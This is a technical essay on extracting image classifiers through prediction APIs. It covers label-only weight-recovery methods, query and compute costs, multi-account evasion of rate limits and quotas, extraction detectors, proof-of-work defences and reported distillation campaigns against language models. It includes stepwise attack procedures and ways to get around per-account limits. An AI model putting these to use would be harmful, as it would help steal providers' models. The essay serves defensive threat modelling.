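An adversary can need far fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose a classifier takes one number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" above some threshold. An adversary who sends random numbers needs roughly 1/ε queries to locate the threshold within ε, or about 1,000 for an error of 0.001. An adversary who sends 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, halves the remaining range each time and needs only ten.

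For a linear classifier with two classes and d input numbers, Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a method that takes about

2d · log(1/ε)

label-only queries. That count comes from experiments and isn't a theorem. With 64 inputs and an error of 0.01 it gives about 590 queries. In their own tests, nine cents' worth of Amazon queries was enough to extract most linear classifiers, and $3.65 was enough when the server gave random wrong answers at a fixed rate.

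For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same formula gives about 1.4 million queries, far more than the 12,000 used to copy Microsoft's much more complicated model. The formula counts the queries needed to bring the copy's weights within a distance ε of the target's, so the copy has to be right in every direction, including directions in which photographs never vary. An imitator only needs similar answers on ordinary pictures and can tolerate errors on one in six.

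The large savings from choosing queries also depend on assumptions that an image classifier doesn't meet. The adversary must know a class of models that contains the target and have an efficient way to search it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues demonstrate the savings for linear models, decision trees and kernel support vector machines, but not for deep networks. When the target is a single threshold, the best query is always the middle of the remaining range, but nobody knows how to find an image that rules out half of the remaining possibilities for a deep network. Orekondy and colleagues found that the obvious substitute, querying images on which the classifier is unsure, did badly because the images that confused the target were mostly irrelevant to its task.

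Even for random queries, the theory underestimates how many are needed. It predicts that halving the error of a linear classifier takes roughly twice as many examples. In the Microsoft test, reducing the disagreement from 31% to 16% took 48 times as many.

More recent theory has stayed with simple models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work that compares the number of queries an adversary makes with the fewest needed if the target model were known in advance. It also covers APIs that return a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have received a different answer. If the classifier is linear and distance is measured in a straight line, one counterfactual reveals all the weights, because the shortest path to the boundary runs in the direction of the weights. A company that returns counterfactuals therefore can't rely on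 a query limit to protect a linear model.

Sanyal and colleagues take Chandrasekaran and colleagues' work as proof that extraction is inevitable within some number of queries. Even if that is right, the number could be far too large to matter in practice. A company also can't use the theory to choose a safe query limit. The theory turns a good learning method into an attack, so it can show that a certain number of queries is enough to extract the model, but not that a smaller number is too few.

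## How many queries the exact weights take

An adversary can also try to calculate the classifier's weights instead of training a model to imitate its behaviour. This works on some networks even when the API returns only labels, and it gives a closer copy but takes far more queries. The largest trained network that anyone appears to have recovered completely from labels has about 14,000 weights, and the attack used 106 billion queries.

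### Flat pieces and creases

Take a network with one input and one ReLU unit, which turns negative sums into zero:

f(x) = 2 · max(0, 3x − 6) + 1

When x is below 2, the sum 3x − 6 is negative, so the unit outputs zero and the network outputs 1. Above 2, the network's output rises by 6 each time x rises by 1. The graph has two straight pieces that meet in a crease at x = 2.

An adversary who knows there is one crease, somewhere between 1 and 3, can find it with four queries. The answers f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 1 give the flat piece. The answers f(3) = 7 and f(4) = 13 give the line 6x − 11, which has a slope of 6 and meets the flat piece at the crease, x = 2. As explained earlier, no query can reveal that the 6 is the product of 2 and 3, but a copy doesn't need the two factors.

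With thousands of inputs, each linear piece covers a region of a high-dimensional space, and each crease is a surface between two regions. As in the attack by Milli and colleagues, the gradient jumps at a first-layer unit's crease by a multiple of that unit's weights. An adversary who sees precise scores can estimate this jump.

This leaves the sign of the multiple unknown. In the example, the output is flat on the left, so the unit must be off there. In a larger network, other units are on at both sides, so neither side is flat. A slope that increases by 6 at x = 2 could then come from a unit that switches on, 6 · max(0, x − 2), or from one that switches off, 6 · max(0, 2 − x). The two differ by the straight line 6x − 12, which the other units could account for. Each unit has two possible signs, so a layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible combinations of signs.

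### Raw scores

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov turned this idea into a layer-by-layer attack in their 2020 paper. The adversary finds the creases of the first layer, works out its weights and signs, and then calculates that layer's output for any image. Those outputs are the inputs to the second layer, which the adversary extracts in the same way. The target networks had between 210 and 100,480 weights, and the largest had a single hidden layer. The attack found the signs by trying combinations, which limited it to small or shallow networks.

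In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs without trial and error in a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million weights, but they relied on the 2020 method for the weights themselves. Foerster and colleagues combined the two steps for networks of up to 100 units, and Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues did so for deeper trained networks in 2026. All of this work assumes the API returns raw scores, usually with 64-bit precision.

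### The same creases from labels

Several of these researchers thought that returning only labels would stop the attack. A small example shows why it doesn't. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x and y, and gives "cat" the score 2 · max(0, 3x − 6) + 1 and "dog" the score y. The label changes where the scores are equal, at

y = 2 · max(0, 3x − 6) + 1

The boundary between cat and dog has the same shape as the graph in the first example, including the crease. To find its height at x = 3, the adversary tries values of y between 0 and 16 and halves the range after each answer. After 44 queries, the adversary knows the height to within a trillionth. Finding four such heights takes 176 queries, compared with four queries using raw scores.

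In a real network the adversary doesn't know where the creases are and has to look for them:

1. Pick two random inputs with different labels, and halve the distance between them until a point on the boundary appears.
2. Find a second boundary point nearby, and follow the boundary in a straight line through both.
3. Stop when the line leaves the boundary. The boundary has probably bent there because it crossed a crease.
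4. Measure the boundary's tilt on each side of the bend, by nudging every input value in turn and searching for the boundary again.
5. Collect many of these crease points, group those that belong to the same unit, and solve for its weights.

Labels show the direction in which the scores tilt but not how steeply, so one crease point isn't enough to determine a unit's weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) shows that two distinct crease points are generally enough to determine a first-layer unit's weights up to sign and scale. Deeper units usually need more, because some of their inputs are zero at any given point, and the weight on a zero input can't be determined there.

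The first label-only attack came from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. For a network with d inputs, n units and k hidden layers, and a chosen precision ε, it needs roughly

queries: d · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε)

computing steps: n · 2^(n² + n + k)

Recovering the exact weights takes about 650,000 queries with 1,024 inputs, four units and a precision of one part in a trillion, and about 6 × 10²³ with 784 inputs and 64 units. The attack also handled only classifiers with a single output, and its targets had at most four units.

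Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, replaced the exponential steps. They report extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 units and 935,370 weights, which would be an enormous advance on four units. (They describe the older attack's query count as polynomial, though its own formula doubles with every added unit.)

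### Polynomial growth and real costs

An attack is polynomial if the number of queries it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If the queries grow with the cube of the number of units, doubling the units multiplies the queries by eight. That is much better for the adversary than if the queries doubled with every added unit. But a company can't work out from this how many queries an attack on its own classifier would take, because the starting figure could be a thousand or a trillion.

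According to Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the 935,370-weight test on a trained network calculated the boundary's tilts from the real weights and read off which units were on. An outsider would have to work these out from labels. A later version of the paper does include an attack that uses only labels, but its target is a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Instead of training that network, its builders chose weights at right angles to one another, which makes the signs much easier to find.

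The test also left out the time needed to group the crease points. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated that the original method would need 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for 100,000 points in the first layer of a network of the same size. That method compares pairs of points with a slow matrix calculation. Their method first derives an approximate weight vector from each point and then compares the vectors, and it finished the layer in 6.4 hours. A company that had based its compute budget on the older figure would have overestimated the time by a factor of 130,000.

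The faster method didn't reduce the number of queries. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 units, using only its output labels. Recovering the first layer's weights, without their signs, took 21 million queries. The second layer took 1.8 billion, and 4.9 billion recovered only 26 of the 64 units in the third.

### Units that never switch

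The polynomial claim was challenged in October 2025. The method finds a unit by its crease, so it needs some inputs that switch the unit on and others that switch it off. Some units deep in a network rarely switch. For example, if h is the output of an earlier ReLU unit, h is never negative, so the unit max(0, 3h + 6) is always on and no input can reach its crease.

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) looked for units that rarely switch between on and off. Their networks had 20 layers with 256 units per hidden layer and were trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They fed in random noise and recorded how often each unit was on. The chance of switching for the unit that switched least often fell exponentially with depth. Each unit's share of the crease points was proportional to its chance of switching, so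 a unit that is off for one input in a million turns up about a thousand times less often than one that is off for one in a thousand. The number of queries needed to find the rarest units therefore also grows exponentially with depth.

The adversary can ignore a unit that is always off, because it contributes nothing. A unit that is always on contributes to every answer, so leaving it out distorts the weights calculated for the next layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one such unit in the ninth layer, adding more crease points reduced the errors in the tenth, but only to a certain level.

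They also propose a remedy. A unit passes along its weighted sum unchanged while it is on, so if it is nearly always on, the adversary can work out its combined effect with the next layer from that layer's creases. The copy then gives the same answers whenever the unit is on. This weakens the objection considerably for an adversary who wants a working copy and can accept a few wrong answers on extremely rare inputs. Their argument still rules out any general guarantee that the 2024 attack takes a polynomial number of queries.

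### A complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026 the same researchers carried out the whole attack on trained networks, using only labels. They attacked four small classifiers, two trained on digits and two on clothing. All had 784 inputs, ten classes and hidden layers of 16 units.

The main advance was in finding the signs. The older method followed the boundary in both directions from a crease point to see which side changed sooner, and repeated this for 100 to 1,000 points per unit. The new method needs no extra queries because it uses tilts the adversary has already measured. On the side where a unit is on, its weights form part of the boundary's tilt, so the weights and the tilt tend to line up more strongly there. In a separate test on a wider network, with error-free measurements supplied, the new method found 506 of 510 signs from 50 crease points per unit, while the older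 method found 337.

| Target | Weights | Crease points collected | Queries | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four hidden layers | 13,546 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion (2^32.31) | 98.5% |
| Clothing, four hidden layers | 13,546 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion (2^32.30) | 100.0% |
| Digits, six hidden layers | 14,090 | 400,000 | 106 billion (2^36.62) | 99.9% |
| Clothing, six hidden layers | 14,090 | 400,000 | 106 billion (2^36.62) | 99.7% |

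Even the smaller count would take about 17 years at the example's ten queries a second and cost $5.3 million. Collecting crease points took more than 99.8% of the queries in every attack. The remaining calculations took between two minutes and a little over an hour.

Each crease point took about 265,000 queries in all four attacks, because the adversary has to measure the slope on both sides of the crease, with a separate search for each of the 784 input values on each side. The deeper networks had only 4% more weights but took 20 times as many queries, because the attack collected 20 times as many points. Some weights in the deeper layers can be recovered only from points where a particular earlier unit is on, and such points can be rare.

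The agreement figures were measured on random noise, not pictures. After scaling, the recovered weights of each hidden unit were within 0.00001 of the real ones, so agreement on pictures is probably high too. But the attack skipped units that were on for at most 1% of the noise (three in one network and one in another), and a picture of a shoe might switch on one of those units.

### Convolutional networks

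The networks discussed so far connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, but most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small table of weights, called the kernel, across the picture. This helps the adversary, because a crease point from any part of the picture gives information about the same few weights. Chen and colleagues therefore pool crease points from the whole layer.

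Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the output also has a crease wherever two values tie for largest. The earlier method could not interpret these creases, but each one adds an equation for the kernel's weights, because at a tie the kernel gives the same sum on two patches of the input.

The table compares attacks on LeNet-5, a digit classifier from the 1990s, and on a smaller network with two convolutional layers. The LeNet-5 figures for raw scores and for average pooling come from earlier attacks that Chen and colleagues cite.

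| Target | Answers used | What the attack recovered | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Labels | Both convolutional layers, 50 kernel weights | 342 million | 1.5 |
| LeNet-5, max pooling | Labels | Both convolutional layers, 2,550 kernel weights | 2.1 billion | 12.7 |
| LeNet-5, max pooling | Raw scores | Both convolutional layers | 164 million | 42.1 |
| LeNet-5, average pooling | Labels | Second convolutional layer | 5.4 billion | 190.8 |

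Hiding the scores raised the number of queries for LeNet-5 with max pooling about 13-fold. This increase is small compared with the gap between either count and the few thousand queries that imitation can take. None of these attacks recovered the fully connected layers that follow; the adversary would need the methods described earlier to recover those.

The attacks in the table also require the adversary to know the architecture. In the attack by Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier, the adversary knows only the number of inputs and outputs, but infers the architecture from the weights as it recovers them. If a unit's nonzero weights fill a five-by-five square of the image, the kernel is five by five. The smallest distance between two such squares is the step by which the kernel moves. Squares cut off at the image's edge show that the layer pads its input with zeros, and the number of distinct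 kernels is the number of channels.

On a small network with two convolutional layers and raw scores, the whole attack took 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes. Learning the layout required no extra queries, because the attack inferred it from 214,000 of the queries it already needed to recover the weights. The method also correctly identified every setting of another toy network, built with a different kernel size, stride or type of pooling in each convolutional layer.

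### Inputs and answers at a real API

All these attacks assume that the adversary can feed the network any numbers, and most specify that the network calculates with 64-bit precision. A customer of an image classifier instead sends a picture, and each value in an ordinary picture file is a whole number from 0 to 255, which the server usually rescales to a small fixed range.

The limited range of pixel values can keep queries from reaching a crease. If x in the one-unit example were a pixel value between 0 and 1, every picture would produce the output 1, and the crease at x = 2 would never appear. The adversary couldn't recover the unit's weights, but a copy without the unit would still be right about every picture, so the classifier's behaviour would not be protected.

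The whole-number steps are a more serious obstacle. The search in the cat-and-dog example halved its range 44 times, but with 256 levels the adversary can halve it only eight times before reaching two neighbouring values with nothing between them. That makes every measured tilt less precise, and creases that lie close together become impossible to tell apart. Changing many pixels at once might restore some precision, since a combination of whole-number steps can move the scores by less than any single step does. No published weight recovery appears to have worked through 8-bit images, so nobody knows how much the whole-number steps would hinder one.

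Resizing on the server is usually a minor obstacle to the attack. If the server shrinks a picture from 1,000 pixels across to 224, each new value is an average of about 20 old ones, and averages can fall between whole numbers. Unless the server rounds them again, resizing gives the adversary finer control over the input. The adversary can also usually avoid resizing by sending pictures that are already the right size. Lossy compression on the server probably hinders the attack more, because it alters the tiny differences the adversary is trying to send.

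Low precision inside the network would also make the exact weights harder to recover. Many companies run classifiers with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. These numbers hold about three significant digits, so two inputs that differ by a trillionth become the same input.

Rounding the scores is a weaker defence. If the API rounds scores to one decimal place, each can be off by up to 0.05, so a slope measured over a distance of 1 can be off by up to 0.1. Over a distance of 10, the maximum error falls to 0.01, as long as no other crease lies in between. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noman and colleagues tested rounding and found that it disrupted the original attack, but that a version measuring over longer distances still recovered the models.

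Wu and colleagues broke TraintoDefend, a defence published in 2025 that works during training. It pushes units towards similar weights, in the hope that they will switch together and blur each other's creases. Existing attacks did not break it within 48 hours because they grouped the measurements wrongly, even though the similar units still had separate creases. With a better grouping rule and raw scores, recovery of the protected layer rose from 0% to 100% on six small networks.

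### The distance to a production classifier

ResNet-18, a modest architecture by current standards, has about 11 million weights, nearly 800 times as many as the largest network in the September 2026 test. ViT-L/16 has more than 21,000 times as many as that test network. ResNets also have connections that skip layers, and vision transformers generally replace ReLU with smooth functions, which don't produce the sharp creases that ReLU does. Researchers have extended the raw-score attacks to some functions other than ReLU, but the complete label-only attack covers only plain stacks of ReLU layers.

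The number of input values may be the bigger problem for the adversary. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 192 times as many values as a digit in the test. If the number of queries needed to measure a tilt keeps growing in proportion to the number of values, a single crease point would take about 50 million queries, more than twice what Truong and colleagues used to copy a whole CIFAR-10 classifier. This is a rough extrapolation, and someone may well find a way to measure tilts with fewer queries. Ito and colleagues name that as the next thing to work on.

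Recovering only part of the weights doesn't help an attacker much either. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt two CIFAR-10 classifiers from partly recovered weights, using help that no outsider would have, including gradients, hidden activations and some of the real weights. They then trained the rest on the target's labels. The rebuilt classifiers matched the originals' predictions on 56% and 58% of images. That was better than the copies they trained on labels alone, but far below the 94% that Raj and Varma reached on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries and a good pretrained model.

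A company that trained its whole network can therefore reasonably assume, for now, that nobody will calculate the weights through the API. The assumption fails for a company that took a public model and trained only the last layer, because an adversary who knows which model it was can run every other layer without the API. For the ten-class ViT-L/16 classifier described earlier, the remaining unknowns are 1,024 weights and a constant for the difference between any two logits. If the API returns unrounded probabilities, each query gives one linear equation for every such difference, so 1,025 sufficiently varied photographs are enough to solve for all the unknowns. The photographs can be ordinary 8-bit files, and the queries cost about a dollar.

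## Limits on queries and computing, and whether they hold

The example service allows each account ten queries a second and 100,000 a month. An adversary with one account would need more than 16 years to copy the classifier without any images, but only 20 minutes with 12,000 suitable photographs. The limits also apply to each account separately, and the adversary in the threat model is a person or company that may hold thousands of accounts.

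### Rate limit, quota and query budget

A common way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. The server keeps a counter for each account, which starts at, say, 100 tokens. Every query uses up one token. The server adds ten tokens a second but never lets the count rise above 100, and it refuses queries while the count is at zero. In t seconds, an account can therefore make at most

queries = 100 + 10t

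A full bucket of 100 tokens, refilled at ten a second, allows 700 queries in the first minute and 864,100 in the first day. The stored tokens let a customer upload a small album at once after a quiet period, but they make little difference to a long attack. Batch requests matter much more. If the server takes one token per request and a request can hold 64 images, the limit rises from ten images a second to 640.

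A quota needs only a second counter, which goes up with each query and resets every month. If it resets on the first of the month, an account can use one quota in the last three hours of March and another in the first three hours of April. Counting queries over the previous 30 days instead closes this gap.

The query budget, by contrast, is an assumption about the adversary and not a setting on the server. For k accounts and m months, the example limits give

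B = k · m · 100,000

The formula omits the rate limit because the limit would matter only if it allowed less than one query every 26 seconds.

### What one account can do

The table applies the example limits to four attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Queries | One account, rate limit only | One account, with quota | Accounts needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Microsoft's facial-expression service | 12,000 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 |
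| 50,000 images sent ten times each to average out noise | 500,000 | 14 hours | 5 months | 5 |
| Data-free copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier | 20 million | 23 days | 200 months | 200 |
| Exact weights of a small digit classifier | 5.3 billion | 17 years | 4,400 years | 53,000 |

The rate limit alone allows about 315 million queries a year, which is enough for every attack here except the last. It keeps one customer from overloading the server but does very little to prevent copying. To make 12,000 queries take 30 days, the company would have to limit each customer to one query every 3.6 minutes, and a kennel with 20 photographs to check would wait more than an hour.

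The quota is more effective. With it, the data-free attack would take longer than the product's lifetime instead of three weeks. It can't give the same protection against an adversary with good images, even if the company makes it a hundred times smaller. At 1,000 queries a month, completing the copy of Microsoft's service would take a year. But about 1,000 queries were enough for 77% agreement, compared with 84% at the end, so the adversary would have a copy nearly as good after the first month.

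### Many accounts

A per-account limit restricts an adversary only if accounts are hard to get. The best-documented evidence that they are easy to get comes from language models, which answer in text and attract much richer adversaries than a dog-breed classifier would. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is less than 1% of one month's allowance under the example quota.

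Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's campaign, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot's and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek's. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each must have made several thousand exchanges on average, far below 100,000.

Other reports describe similar activity. A White House memo, quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that began by early July. The operators worked through the model's ordinary interface, as an extraction adversary does, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

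With 24,000 accounts, the example quota would allow 2.4 billion queries a month, and the weight recovery that takes one account 4,400 years would take a little over two months. The 16 million exchanges aren't a guide to how many queries it takes to copy an image classifier, because an exchange with a language model can return pages of text, while a classifier returns a few numbers.

This adversary would still pay $5.3 million at the example price to recover 13,546 weights, and would send more than 900 queries a second, which a small company would notice on its servers. The data-free attack is the more realistic threat, because 200 accounts could finish it in a month without any of them exceeding its quota.

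### Identity checks and shared limits

The company can make accounts harder to open. After the February campaigns, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudulent accounts had used most. A company that offers free trials or academic discounts for its image API should probably tighten checks on those accounts first.

The company can also look for accounts that belong together and apply one limit to the whole group. Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts, and in one campaign it found identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If an adversary holds 200 accounts and the company sorts them into ten groups with one quota each, the adversary's monthly total falls from 20 million queries to one million, and the data-free attack takes 20 months instead of one.

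Legitimate accounts can also look linked. Two departments of one university may share a network address and a payment card, and a photo agency may run the same program for several clients. A shared quota of 100,000 could cut these customers off mid-task, so the company would need a quick way for them to prove they are separate.

A smaller quota for new accounts gives limited protection against an attacker with many accounts. If each account were limited to 1,000 queries in its first month, 24,000 accounts could still make 24 million queries that month.

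A cap on total queries from all customers would limit the adversary no matter how many accounts it held, but honest customers would have to share the cap. A service with 1,000 customers who send 20,000 images each already answers 20 million queries a month, as many as the whole data-free attack uses. A cap low enough to stop that attack would also block customers' normal use, and an adversary could use up the allowance just to lock other customers out.

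### Detecting extraction from the queries

The company can examine queries instead of counting them. PRADA, a detector published in 2019, measures how far apart a customer's images are, pixel by pixel. By this measure, a photograph of a husky is close to a slightly altered copy of itself but far from a photograph of a different husky. PRADA is based on the assumption that the distances between an honest customer's images follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that an adversary who mixes real images with artificial ones will disturb it.

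That assumption fails against an adversary who sends only real photographs. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, point out that PRADA doesn't carry over to attacks such as Knockoff Nets for this reason. VarDetect (2021) instead collects suspicious images and looks for queries that resemble them, which works only if the adversary's images differ clearly from the relevant ones. Later detectors target attacks that use unrelated photographs, but according to Dziedzic and colleagues, the detectors' designers assumed access to data from the attacker they wanted to catch.

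As Ullah and Khojasteh pointed out, none of this helps much against an adversary who has relevant images. An animal charity sorting 50,000 dog photographs may send the same files as the adversary.

These detectors also have to store some record of every customer's past queries, which gets expensive as the service grows. If an attacker spreads queries across many accounts, each account's history may be too short to reveal a pattern unless the company has already linked the accounts.

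False alarms also limit how strictly the company can act on a detector's warnings. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of honest queries. A customer who uses the full monthly quota would set it off about 100 times. Even a customer who sends only 1,000 images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The company therefore can't ban customers on the first alarm and has to decide how many it will tolerate.

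A detector that classifies whole accounts has a similar problem, because adversaries are rare. If the service has 10,000 honest customers and five adversaries, a detector that catches all five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest customers will flag 15 accounts, ten of them honest. An employee could check 15 accounts by hand, but an automatic system would ban two honest customers for every adversary.

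### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

The most encouraging figure comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This figure does not measure the effect of query limits.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a reduction of 10 to 100 times in "reasoning tokens", which are pieces of the working that Claude writes out before it answers. Much of the defence involves restricting who can see this reasoning and blocking requests that try to extract it. An image classifier has nothing similar to hide. The nearest equivalent is to stop returning scores, which removes far less of what an imitator needs.

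Even for language models, an attacker can train a good copy on less informative answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

Other parts of the defence would carry over to an image API. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests so that failed attempts cost money. It charges only where its detectors raise false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a customer can still pay for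 a legitimate request that a detector blocks.

Two hours is fast for an investigation, but at the example service's ten queries a second, an account could send 72,000 images before the company bans it. That is six times as many as it took to copy Microsoft's service. The ban stops further queries, but the adversary keeps the stored answers.

Anthropic doesn't know how long the reduction will last. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the measures together. The estimate can also include only distillers that Anthropic has identified.

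The defence has also cost Anthropic meaningful revenue, 许 reports, because distillers are paying customers and the company turned away trillions of tokens' worth of their traffic. Such losses would matter more to the provider of a small image API. A suspicious account that uses its full quota pays $100 a month, perhaps more than most honest customers do, which gives whoever decides on the ban a reason to hope that the account is honest.

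### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance generally tells providers to limit queries but not how tightly. The UK code of practice gives access rate limits as an example of a control, and ETSI's baseline standard, which grew out of that code, takes the same approach. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, lists limits on the number and rate of a user's queries as a mitigation. A company could follow all three with the example's limit of ten queries a second, and an attacker could still copy its model in 20 minutes. NIST's warning that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits fits the evidence better.

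In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave more specific advice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The document accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American language models since at least late 2024, and recommends three actions.

The first measure is to detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Three signs are heavier use than the customer's subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs also apply readily to image classifiers. In the example, an account might open at noon and use up its monthly quota by three o'clock. It may belong to a customer with an old archive to sort, so the provider has reason to ask about the usage but not to ban the account.

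The second recommendation is to subtly alter responses to suspected distillers, much as *Caliber* adds noise for flagged accounts. The agencies also report that distillers test answer quality to detect such countermeasures, so the company shouldn't count on the changes going unnoticed.

The third is to share information among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several of them may look small to each. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Such sharing probably helps an image company less, since most of its rivals will have trained classifiers on different classes. But a payment processor or a cloud provider may recognise fraudulent accounts that the company has never seen.

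### The compute budget

API limits do not restrict an adversary's compute budget, because the company cannot see or control what the adversary does on its own machines.

This matters less than it sounds, because most published attacks run short of queries first. Take a ResNet-18 copy trained on 12,000 photographs for 200 passes. The network needs about 1.8 billion multiplications and additions to classify one 224-by-224 image, and a training step takes roughly three times as much. The whole training run comes to

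1.8 billion × 3 × 12,000 × 200 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶

multiplications, each with an addition. A graphics card that manages 20 trillion operations a second would finish in about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the queries take at ten a second. In the recovery of exact weights, the imbalance is enormous. The smaller attacks would take 17 years of queries at that rate, followed by little more than an hour of calculation at most.

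Some attacks that try to recover a model's weights have lacked enough computing power to finish. A company would be unwise to rely on that limit, because a better way to group crease points cut one estimate of the time needed from 94 years to 6.4 hours.

An adversary can also replace some queries with computing. In one attack that Dziedzic and colleagues tested, the adversary made 8,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained the copy with MixMatch, a method that also learns from unlabelled images, using another 8,000 images that it never sent to the API. The copy was 91.7% accurate, while a copy trained in the ordinary way on the answers to 9,000 queries reached only 65.7%. The two copies also differed in architecture and length of training, so the gap can't all be credited to the unlabelled images. Still, the adversary got a much more accurate copy with fewer queries by doing more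 computing on its own machines.

A company that relies on its quota is therefore safer assuming that the adversary has a large compute budget. The threat model could state that the adversary can afford to spend as much on rented computing as the copied classifier is worth.

### Making each query cost computing

The company can't cap the adversary's computing, but it can force the adversary to use some to get predictions. Dziedzic and colleagues propose a proof of work, a puzzle that the customer's machine must solve before it receives a prediction.

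They use HashCash, the puzzle behind bitcoin mining. It relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a string of bits that looks random. The server sends a short text, and the customer's program has to find an ending for it such that the hash of the whole begins with k zeros. No known shortcut exists, so the program tries one ending after another. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which gives

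expected attempts = 2ᵏ

With k = 20 leading zero bits, the client must compute about a million hashes on average to find an answer, which the server checks with a single hash. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, so the server can adjust the difficulty in steps. The original version counted zeros in hexadecimal, where each extra digit multiplies the work by 16. Five zeros usually took less than a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven up to 511 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues switched to counting bits for finer control.

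A fixed puzzle would burden honest customers and adversaries equally. The calibrated version makes the puzzle harder for customers whose queries seem to reveal more. To estimate this, the company divides its training images into, say, 50 parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on every query. If 48 of them output "husky", the answer depends little on any particular training image, so the query counts as revealing little. If the vote splits, the query counts as revealing more. The calculation comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an answer can reveal about the individual records behind it.

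The server adds up each customer's costs and compares the total with what an honest customer would have run up after the same number of queries. If x is the difference, the time the puzzle should take is

time = aˣ

where the company chooses a. Dziedzic and colleagues set it to 1.0075, which kept the total time for their model honest customer below twice the original. A second formula converts the desired time into a number of zeros.

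The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10. The unrelated photographs come from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer, relevant images | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 65.7% |
| Adversary with relevant images, using MixMatch | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
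| Knockoff Nets, unrelated photographs | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Knockoff Nets, unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Data-free attack | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles slow Knockoff Nets down by a factor of more than 160, a bigger effect than almost any other defence achieves without changing the predictions. But they delay the adversary who makes the best copy by only 31 seconds. The privacy estimate measures how much an answer reveals about the training images, not how much it helps someone train a copy. An answer about an ordinary photograph reveals little about any one training image, but it is exactly the kind of answer that an imitator with relevant images wants.

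Even the larger delays may not deter adversaries. If the puzzles take a day on one machine, an adversary can finish sooner by renting a faster machine or dividing the puzzles among several. Proof of work sets a minimum amount of computation for the attack, but it doesn't limit how much computing power the adversary can use.

The assumed honest customer is also idealised, sending the same kinds of images that the classifier was trained on, in random order. A charity whose volunteers upload blurred photographs of crossbreeds would get more split votes and harder puzzles. Customers with slow machines would wait longest, and waiting times vary widely by chance, because the standard deviation of the number of attempts is about as large as the average.

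Dziedzic and colleagues tested adversaries who knew about the defence and chose their queries to reduce the computing it required of them. One adversary chose the images for which the classifier's predictions were most certain. It had to do less computing than a customer who chose images at random, but in most cases its copy of the classifier was worse.

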